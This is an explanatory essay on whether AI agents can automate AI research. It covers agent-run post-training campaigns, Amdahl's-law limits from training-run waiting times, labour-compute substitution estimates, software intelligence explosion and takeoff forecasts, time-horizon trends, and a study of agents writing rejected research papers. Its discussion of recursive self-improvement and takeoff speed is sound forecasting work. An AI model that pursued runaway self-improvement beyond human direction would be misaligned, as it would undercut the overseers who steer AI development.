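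The Amazon team ran the same system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, the largest in any of these studies. There are no human results to compare with at those sizes, so the team claims only that the loop ran to the end, not that the recipes were good.

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a broader task on a smaller model. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight GPUs, had to turn a pretrained 4-billion-parameter base model into a general assistant. Each stage of post-training has a different objective, so the agents had no single loss to watch. To judge a recipe, they had to finish the training and then run a set of tests, which could take hours. They started 500 jobs in 104 hours, nearly five an hour between them. The campaign cost about $12,000, including the agents.

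The team compared the result with the official assistant that the model's developer, Alibaba, had built from the same base. It used the six tests that the agents could see and a matching set that the agents didn't know existed:

| Model | Tests the agents could see | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| Agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Official assistant | 66.5 | 47.9 |

The hidden tests confirm that most of the gain was real, but not that the agents beat the official model. With the settings the agents had used during the campaign, their model averaged 66.1 over three evaluation seeds and the official one averaged 66.4. Those seeds vary only the model's answers, so checking whether the agents would find an equally good recipe again would require repeating the campaign.

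The agents combined known methods, including training on worked examples, reinforcement learning and averaging the weights of several models. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same public collection of worked solutions, and they later tried few alternatives. Four copies of one model tend to start with the same approach, so adding copies brings less variety than adding different people might. The agents fixed problems with the length, format and difficulty of the training examples, but they rarely checked whether the answers were correct.

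## How much can automation speed up research if training runs still take as long?

Automating researchers' work can't make an iteration cycle shorter than the time they spend waiting for runs. Suppose a cycle takes ten days, with six spent waiting for runs and four spent thinking, coding and reading results. An AI that did the four days of work ten times faster would finish it in 0.4 days, shortening the cycle to 6.4 days. The laboratory would then complete 1.56 times as many cycles in the same period. An infinitely fast AI would shorten the cycle to six days, allowing 1.67 times as many.

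If w is the share of the cycle spent waiting, and automation makes everything else k times faster, the speed-up is

S = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

If a fraction w of research time is spent waiting for training runs, and those runs still take as long, automating everything else can speed up research by at most a factor of 1/w. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use for programs in which only part of the calculation can be spread over many processors.

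| Share of cycle spent waiting | Other work 2 times faster | Other work 10 times faster | Other work infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 30% | 1.54 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 60% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The formula describes a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last. A laboratory can raise its total output by more than the formula predicts if it has chips to run other projects during the wait. The formula also assumes that the wait stays at six days, but researchers can shorten it in several ways.

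### Ways to shorten the wait

The most effective way to shorten the wait is usually to test ideas on a smaller model first. Suppose the laboratory gives every idea a six-hour test and only the best fifth get the six-day run. The average wait per idea falls to 0.25 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.45 days. With 0.4 days of automated work, a cycle averages 1.85 days, 5.4 times faster than the original ten. Small tests alone would have made human researchers 1.8 times faster, and automation alone gave 1.56. The combined gain is much larger than the product of the two because automation saves a larger share of the cycle when the wait is short. However, the laboratory loses any idea that works only in large models.

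Stopping poor runs early helps in the same way. If half of the six-day runs end after two days, the average cycle falls to 1.45 days. The risk of stopping a good run is higher for recipes that start slowly, like the large batches in Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement learning study.

Running experiments in parallel can also reduce waiting, as in the first section's example of an engineer who tests all 127 versions of some code at once instead of seven in turn. An agent could likewise start a follow-up for each possible result before the result arrives. But if every experiment has two possible results, finishing ten rounds in the time of one takes 1,023 runs, of which only ten are used. AI can write the follow-ups with little human effort, but the laboratory still needs enough chips to run them all at once.

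Choosing better experiments reduces the number of runs a lab needs, even if each run takes as long. About 3 percent of the changes that Karpathy's agent tried were improvements. An agent with better judgement that reached 6 percent would need half as many runs per improvement.

Researchers can also make the training code faster. METR puts the human labour behind each 1 percent gain in the NanoGPT speedrun at $2,500, which is about 16 hours of work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. At that rate, the competition's total 33-fold gain would have taken one person about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

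METR then gave six AI models the March 2026 record and up to $10,000 each to improve it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the agents found their first gains cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches.

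Faster code shortens training runs only if the model stays the same size. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better methods cut the time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Frontier training runs got longer over the same period because developers used the efficiency gains to train larger models.

### Can research labour replace compute?

Automated research may be limited more by compute than by calendar time, since parallel runs need more chips and small tests are only sometimes reliable. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2 percent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a lack of compute.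 If it is below 1, they are complements, and adding labour without compute eventually stops helping.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute from wages, staff, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate was 2.58 when they measured compute in FLOP, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes, but −0.10 when they counted the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

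The same history can support both a high and a low estimate of how easily compute substitutes for researchers, as an invented example shows. Suppose wages stay constant while compute gets ten times cheaper, and companies respond by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. A tenfold change in relative price has produced a hundredfold change in compute per researcher, so the elasticity of substitution is 2. Now suppose the largest models also need 100 times more compute. One experiment at that size then costs ten times more, and each researcher still has the same number of them. The tenfold change in the price of an experiment has not changed the number of experiments per researcher, so the elasticity is 0.

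The data are too limited to show which description is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

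The answer matters most for a software intelligence explosion, a proposed period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. Whitfill and Wu show that this is plausible if the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute is above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion would require each discovery to make the next so much easier that a fixed human staff could have started one, a condition they consider implausible.

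Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, worked through the boundary case, where the elasticity is exactly 1. They first estimated the returns to research, r. Doubling research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2 to the power r, and progress feeds on itself if r is above 1. Their growth rates for OpenAI's compute and staff give r of about 0.96. They estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending, so extra labour alone gets a third of that return, or 0.32. Doubling the AI workforce would then raise software efficiency by only 25 percent. Their other estimates, based on counts of published papers, put r above 1, but the same correction brings those below 1 as well.

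### How fast could progress get with today's chips?

Critics at Epoch AI argued that compute would stop a software explosion early, partly because labour and machinery in American manufacturing have an elasticity of about 0.7. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought examined their argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose labour and compute matter equally today, and AI raises the amount of research labour L-fold while compute stays the same. With an elasticity of σ, progress becomes

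[½ + ½ · L^(−m)]^(−1/m) times as fast, where m = (1 − σ)/σ

As L grows without limit, the term containing it disappears, leaving a maximum speedup of 2^(1/m). When σ is 0.5, m is 1 and the formula is the same as the waiting-time formula with half of each cycle spent waiting.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
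| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No maximum |

With the manufacturing figure, even an unlimited number of perfect researchers would speed up progress only five- or sixfold. Davidson finds this implausibly low, given how many experiments such researchers could shrink, redesign or stop early. A washing machine factory can't save resources in these ways. He also notes that manufacturing studies compare cases where the ratio of labour to capital differs about twofold, whereas automated research could raise it by many orders of magnitude. Those studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. His best guess for the elasticity in AI research is between 0.83 and 1.

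Davidson also argues that FLOP is the wrong measure of what research needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Sceptics reply that progress depends on near-frontier experiments, and that a company can run only a fixed number of these because each might use 1 percent of its compute. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute for ten years, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it once could, but algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

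This is good evidence that progress doesn't depend on the worldwide number of such experiments. It is weaker evidence about the leading companies, whose share of the world's chips has grown.

A better method may also need a larger run before it helps. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. They cite Gundlach and colleagues' finding that past gains were largest at large scale as a reason to take this possibility seriously. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to grow. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs.

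Davidson put the chance at 10 to 40 percent that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. Effective compute is the amount of calculation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods.

### Does every new model have to wait for a training run?

Even if experiments no longer held a laboratory back, it would still have to train each new model, which takes months. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this would slow an acceleration in research but not stop it, because the laboratory can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training.

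Suppose a lab takes 12 months to improve its software and then three months to train a model. Davidson's median estimate is that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of improvement doubles. After five doublings, the software work takes six months but training still takes three, for a total of nine. A sixth doubling lets the lab train an equally capable model with half the compute, which takes 1.5 months on the same chips. The whole cycle then takes 7.5 months, half the original 15.

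Each doubling of the overall pace therefore takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five, or 20 percent more. Training also remains a fifth of the cycle however short the cycle gets, so the laboratory never reaches the limit that a fixed training time would impose. In a more extreme scenario, where a single doubling of efficiency would double the pace, retraining raises the requirement from one doubling to two, or 100 percent more.

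The calculation assumes that software progress would accelerate if training took no time, which is where Davidson and the sceptics in the previous section disagree. It also assumes that a laboratory can divide training among its chips well enough to finish sooner. On the other hand, it assumes that software research stops during training, although in practice the two overlap.

Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model in which the delay is much larger. It starts with an AI that can do all AI research and took 100 days and 10²⁹ FLOP to train. Algorithmic efficiency at first doubles about once a month, roughly ten times faster than today. The laboratory uses half its compute to find better algorithms and half to continue training. The table shows how many months pass before the model's equations reach infinity, though real progress would hit some other limit first.

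| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Starting from a 30-day run | Starting from a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The delay is two- to threefold here, compared with 20 percent in the first calculation, because the spreadsheet starts with a long run when research is already fast. The first calculation assumes that developers shortened their runs gradually as research sped up. The more suddenly automation arrives, the more retraining will delay later progress.

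The spreadsheet also overestimates speed by assuming that new training adds to what the model has already learned, when a developer that changes the architecture usually has to start again. But it leaves out gains that need no pretraining, such as more efficient ways to run a model or further post-training, like the extra reinforcement learning that turned Olmo 3 into Olmo 3.1 Think. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless those gains are large or runs have already shrunk to a month or less.

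Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimate about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten. Another paper on automated research, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), examines only whether AI labour can replace human labour, and leaves limits on training and experimental compute for later work.

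### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists that includes Whitfill and Wu, tried to measure whether AI progress has already begun to sustain its own acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. In their terms, acceleration sustains itself if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

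return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both been growing about threefold a year. They estimated the last number at 6.5, so making algorithms 1 percent more efficient raises the index by about 0.065 points. The product therefore exceeds 1 if one more point on the index makes research more than about 15 percent more productive. At 15 percent, the gain in research improves algorithms by about 15 percent, which adds roughly one more point to the index, so each round of gains is about as large as the last.

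One rough estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which matches a 9 percent gain compounded over 16 points (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). At that rate, each extra point leads to a little more than half a point of further progress.

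Even 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain, and they note that labour is only one input to research. If labour accounts for one-third and compute for two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, making labour four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only 1.6, or about 3 percent per point.

The 15 percent threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite Ho's estimate that it grows tenfold a year when every part of development is counted. With that figure, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7 percent, which the 9 percent estimate would exceed. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in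 six months.

The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for settling the question. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the economists called it a very loose first draft. They wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and that the evidence for each possible bottleneck was not overwhelming. They also expect the effect of capability on research to keep rising.

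### What would tell the views apart?

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and see how much each discovers, as Ho and Whitfill propose. If teams with little compute find nearly as many useful methods as teams with a lot, labour can replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of labour, and using AI agents in place of people to make the experiment cheaper.

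One proposal is a survey that any laboratory could carry out in an afternoon. Managers would estimate how many times as much progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If they answered 1.1, 1.5 and 1.7, compute would be the tighter limit, and automating the researchers' work would add much less progress than its cost savings suggest. Managers could guess wrong, but they know how often their teams are waiting for chips.

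Companies are adding AI labour much faster than chips, which provides an uncontrolled test of whether near-frontier experiments limit the pace of research. If they do, algorithmic efficiency should keep growing at about its old rate despite the extra labour. A clear acceleration would be strong evidence against this limit. Outsiders can't yet make this comparison well, because developers have disclosed little about the training compute of models released since 2024 and haven't published how much they spend on running AI models for research.

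In Davidson's first calculation, developers shorten their training runs as research speeds up, but frontier runs have historically become longer. If a company's research became several times faster while its main runs still took three months, retraining would delay it by more than 20 percent.

Ho and Whitfill also recommend directly testing how often methods found in small runs work in large ones, because compute would limit research less if they reliably did. But only a few companies could complete the test, since checking whether a method works at frontier scale takes a frontier-sized run.

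## Is short-horizon skill enough to automate AI research?

Some researchers think that the skill agents have shown on quick, scored experiments could, with enough agents and chips, automate AI research as a whole. Their argument rests on four claims:

1. Research breaks into short cycles, even when a project takes months.
2. Each cycle produces a result that a program or a person can score quickly.
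3. What works in small experiments usually works in large ones.
4. An AI can learn to choose research directions from short cycles, or can make up for poor choices by trying many more ideas.

A weaker conclusion is that AI could make research many times faster while people still choose the directions. This conclusion hardly depends on the fourth claim, although the time spent waiting for runs still limits the speedup.

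### Cotra's 2022 version

In her 2020 report, Cotra expected that a transformative model would have to do nearly all the scientific work a remote employee can do. It would also have to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, which she thought would take training with long horizons. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) dropped both requirements because she thought automating most of the tasks in machine learning research and engineering would be enough. AI systems that learn as efficiently as people could come later, after less capable ones had sped up the research. For example, if the field needed ten more years to learn how to build an AI scientist, automated developers that made research ten times faster would cut that to one year.

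She thought AI research suited short-horizon training partly because there is so much code to learn from, including companies' internal code and records of programmers' keystrokes. Most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in its code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking behind its experiments. Researchers also have a clear set of things to try, such as small changes to architectures and optimizers, which an AI could search by brute force.

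Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 percent in 2020 to 35 percent in 2022. The first reason on her list, which was roughly in order of importance, was that AI could find small changes that lead to a model able to find bigger ones. But the small changes might run out before they produce such a model, as easy gains did for METR's agents on the NanoGPT speedrun.

Karpathy holds a more practical version of this view. According to Fortune, he predicted that every leading laboratory would use loops like his. His agent worked on only 630 lines of code, and he accepted that the job would be more complex on a frontier laboratory's far larger codebase, but he called it "just engineering".

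*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* defends the weaker conclusion. It lists parts of a researcher's job that developers can train AI to do, such as turning instructions into code, running experiments, finding suspicious logic and flagging runs that go wrong. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and developers can collect many scored examples of each. An AI that did all of them well could speed up research even if it never came up with good ideas itself.

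### Why research taste could be different

Research taste is judgement about which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. Sceptics doubt that an AI can learn it from quick feedback, partly because many research problems have no score.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* uses the word "benchmarkable" for problems that have a precise, automatic test. To write such a test, someone must already know what a solution looks like, so these problems tend to be easier than others. Developers can also train directly on them, so AI systems become unusually good at the tasks that are easiest to measure. The essay contrasts making a web page with inventing the Transformer, but the Transformer is a less clear example because its inventors could test it in small experiments and score each version by the quality of its translations. The scores showed that the design worked, but the inventors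 still had to think of removing the recurrent network.

Feedback is also scarce when an idea has to be judged at full scale. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether an AI picks the better of two recipes 60 percent of the time, rather than the 50 percent expected from chance. By the statistical standards used in earlier sections, it needs roughly 200 comparisons. The invented laboratory that made 12 large trial runs for each new model would get 24 comparisons a year if it built two models a year and each trial settled one comparison, so it would need about eight years. Human researchers also get little full-scale feedback, so they presumably develop most of their taste from smaller experiments, papers and colleagues, and an AI can learn from at least the first two.

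Trying more ideas can replace research taste only where each trial takes little compute. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, compared with one in 50 of an AI's. If a test takes a thousandth of the final run's compute, the AI uses 5 percent of a final run for each success, which a laboratory can easily spare. If an idea shows its value only at a quarter of full scale, the AI uses 12.5 final runs for each success and the researcher uses 1.25. Trying many ideas therefore depends on results from small experiments carrying over to large models.

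Developers pay companies to build practice environments that teach models particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that there would be little point in this if AI systems were close to learning the way people do. Cotra's 2022 argument already allows for systems that don't learn like people, because an AI that stays close to what it has practised may not need to. The two views differ over how often AI research requires something that no one has practised.

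### Two unpublished questions, six days each

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no automatic score. They used the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model no longer resemble the data it was built to handle.

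Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, including a 24-hour extension, and $3,000 for model usage, plus separate GPU credit and full web access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. During the runs, people fixed a bug in the program that operated the agents, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

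Slow experiments don't explain the result. One agent's last big test took nine hours on three GPUs. Both agents had time for many more cycles than they ran, but they used that time badly. The personas agent planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on one method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never seriously reconsidered them. It then argued in its paper that the detector couldn't work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this inference "a huge leap" from a few failed tests.

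The agents had plenty of quick feedback. Each could send its draft to three outside review tools and to a separate copy of the model that acted as a reviewer. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they treated the most serious objections much like the minor ones. Neither started over, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

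If AI reviewers can quickly and reliably tell good research from bad, developers can train agents on their verdicts, even for questions with no numerical score. But both papers reviewed were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers recognized quality or would have rejected any paper.

The team also gave the data question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex program. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left when it began testing its best candidate at larger scale. It found more realistic data than the first agent had, but the team judged that it made no novel contribution either.

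Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't simply report failure, which may have pushed one toward its negative result. Some of the team's leaders say they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

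Before the experiment, the team asked twelve colleagues for predictions. The median colleague gave the agents a 30 percent chance of producing a paper worth at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. The colleagues' predictions about the research were mostly right.

The study shows a gap between engineering and judgement in mid-2026 agents, but not how much it matters. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a known score. If most of it consists of improving a known score, agents that fail at writing an original paper could still do most of a laboratory's work.

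### What laboratories report about themselves

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of creating an automated research intern. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, OpenAI defines this as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, the system carries out research cycles and people choose the direction. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

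People still helped with much of the intern's work. They intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If a project consisted of ten such tasks, each with an even chance of succeeding without help, fewer than one project in 1,000 would finish without anyone stepping in. But an intervention might take only a minute, so the figure is a poor measure of how much labour the agents save.

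OpenAI also published a figure of 3.1 agent workdays, which eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes as a measure of how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. In a September 2026 essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Delegated work can grow while scores stay flat if the company is giving its agents more tasks of a kind they could already do.

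In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development led by its Claude models rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate which work Claude led, and people still supervised that work. A consistent bias in the ratings would distort the level more than the trend, but a new model that rates work differently could distort the trend too.

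Another of Anthropic's measures comes closer to testing research taste. In research sessions, its best model chose a better next step than the human researcher 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to gentic.news. This is evidence that AI can learn some judgement from short cycles. But choosing a good next step is different from knowing when to abandon a project, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents took many sensible steps in directions they should have left. According to the same summary, people are better, for now, at choosing which problems matter and recognizing dead ends.

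Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded on 76 percent of its hardest open-ended tasks in May 2026, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a language model judged whether Anthropic's open-ended sessions succeeded. In their own study, AI reviewers mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that human experts rejected outright. An automatic judge may therefore be more lenient than a specialist.

Kirgis and colleagues also looked for support for OpenAI's July 2026 claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Sol's contribution to the smaller model does not appear in the 81-page technical document that OpenAI published with the models. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how some observers see such uses as the start of a feedback loop, while others see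 ordinary tools in work that people still direct.

### What time horizons can and can't show

*When AI builds itself* reports that METR found a 50 percent time horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR said this was at the upper end of what its existing tasks could measure. Based on the ratio Kwa and colleagues found between 50 and 80 percent horizons, the model's horizon at 80 percent success would be roughly three to four hours.

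These numbers rose faster than well-informed forecasters expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra recalls giving a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, only two and a half months after the previous version came out. Cotra doesn't take that figure literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often had to estimate how long people would need for them.

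A researcher who worked on the original time-horizon paper gives a similar warning in a note for METR. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons were also 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and using a computer than for software tasks.

According to the note, some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, because a failure would have serious consequences or be hard to notice. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, and even 1 percent of faulty tasks would spoil the result. Bad research decisions are often hard to notice, because a wrong conclusion from a small experiment can look exactly like a right one until someone bases a large run on it.

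*The "Length" of "Horizons"* notes that METR suggested a horizon of tens of hours might be enough to automate much of AI research. The best models are now near or within that range, but agents still fail at open-ended research questions. That supports the essay's criticism that METR's tasks all have precise instructions and automatic checks. One commenter replied that messiness affects a model's score but not the trend over time, which was similar for tidier and messier tasks. If that holds for research too, models should improve at messy work just as fast but automate it later.

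### Forecasts for month-long projects

Even if skill at short tasks is not enough, AI might eventually manage long ones. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete would double every 170 days. On that trend, in about four years AI would complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time, and the author expected AI research to start speeding up substantially around then.

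The trend has since looked faster. In *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. In the table, time horizons double every four months from March 2026, starting at 16 hours for 50 percent success and 3.2 hours for 80 percent. A working month is 167 hours, the figure METR uses.

| Task length and success rate | Doublings needed | Date reached |
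|---|---|---|
| One month, 50 percent | 3.4 | Mid-2027 |
| One month, 80 percent | 5.7 | Early 2028 |
| One year, 80 percent | 9.3 | Spring 2029 |
| Three years, 80 percent | 10.9 | Late 2029 |

Kokotajlo used to think that fully automating coding would require an 80 percent horizon of three years. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered this to one year. On this simple trend, the change makes the predicted date only about six months earlier, because a threefold difference is less than two doublings.

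The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), separates coding skill from research taste. Its milestone for the full automation of coding is called the Automated Coder, and the automation of research taste is a later stage. An AI could therefore write all of a laboratory's code while people still choose the experiments. The model forecasts full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expects smaller research speed-ups before that point.

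Such dates depend heavily on assumptions. According to METR's note, changing one setting in this model, how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, can move the arrival of the Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Speculating about horizons of months or years is also fraught, according to the note. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most month-long human projects involve other people, so nobody has defined what a three-year horizon would mean for an AI that gets regular feedback from a manager.

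Whether AI can complete a task may also depend more on how easy the task is to check than on how long it is. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on software engineering tasks that would take people years or decades, if the results are easy to check and the tasks require little new thinking. At 90 percent success, the predicted horizon is hours or days. The essay puts the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30 percent.

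Long tasks of this kind can often be split into short ones. In the comments on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one participant argued that splitting them might add little time, and another agreed that AI with fairly short horizons could then have a large effect. This supports the claim that work breaks into short cycles, but only for projects whose parts someone can define in advance. Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran into trouble when they needed to change their plan because of their results.

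*AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI* is more doubtful, giving only a 15 percent chance that AI systems that complete eight-hour tasks fairly reliably, but can't do longer ones, would more than double the overall pace of AI progress. The author still expects these systems to change how engineers work, and expects much larger speed-ups from more capable ones.
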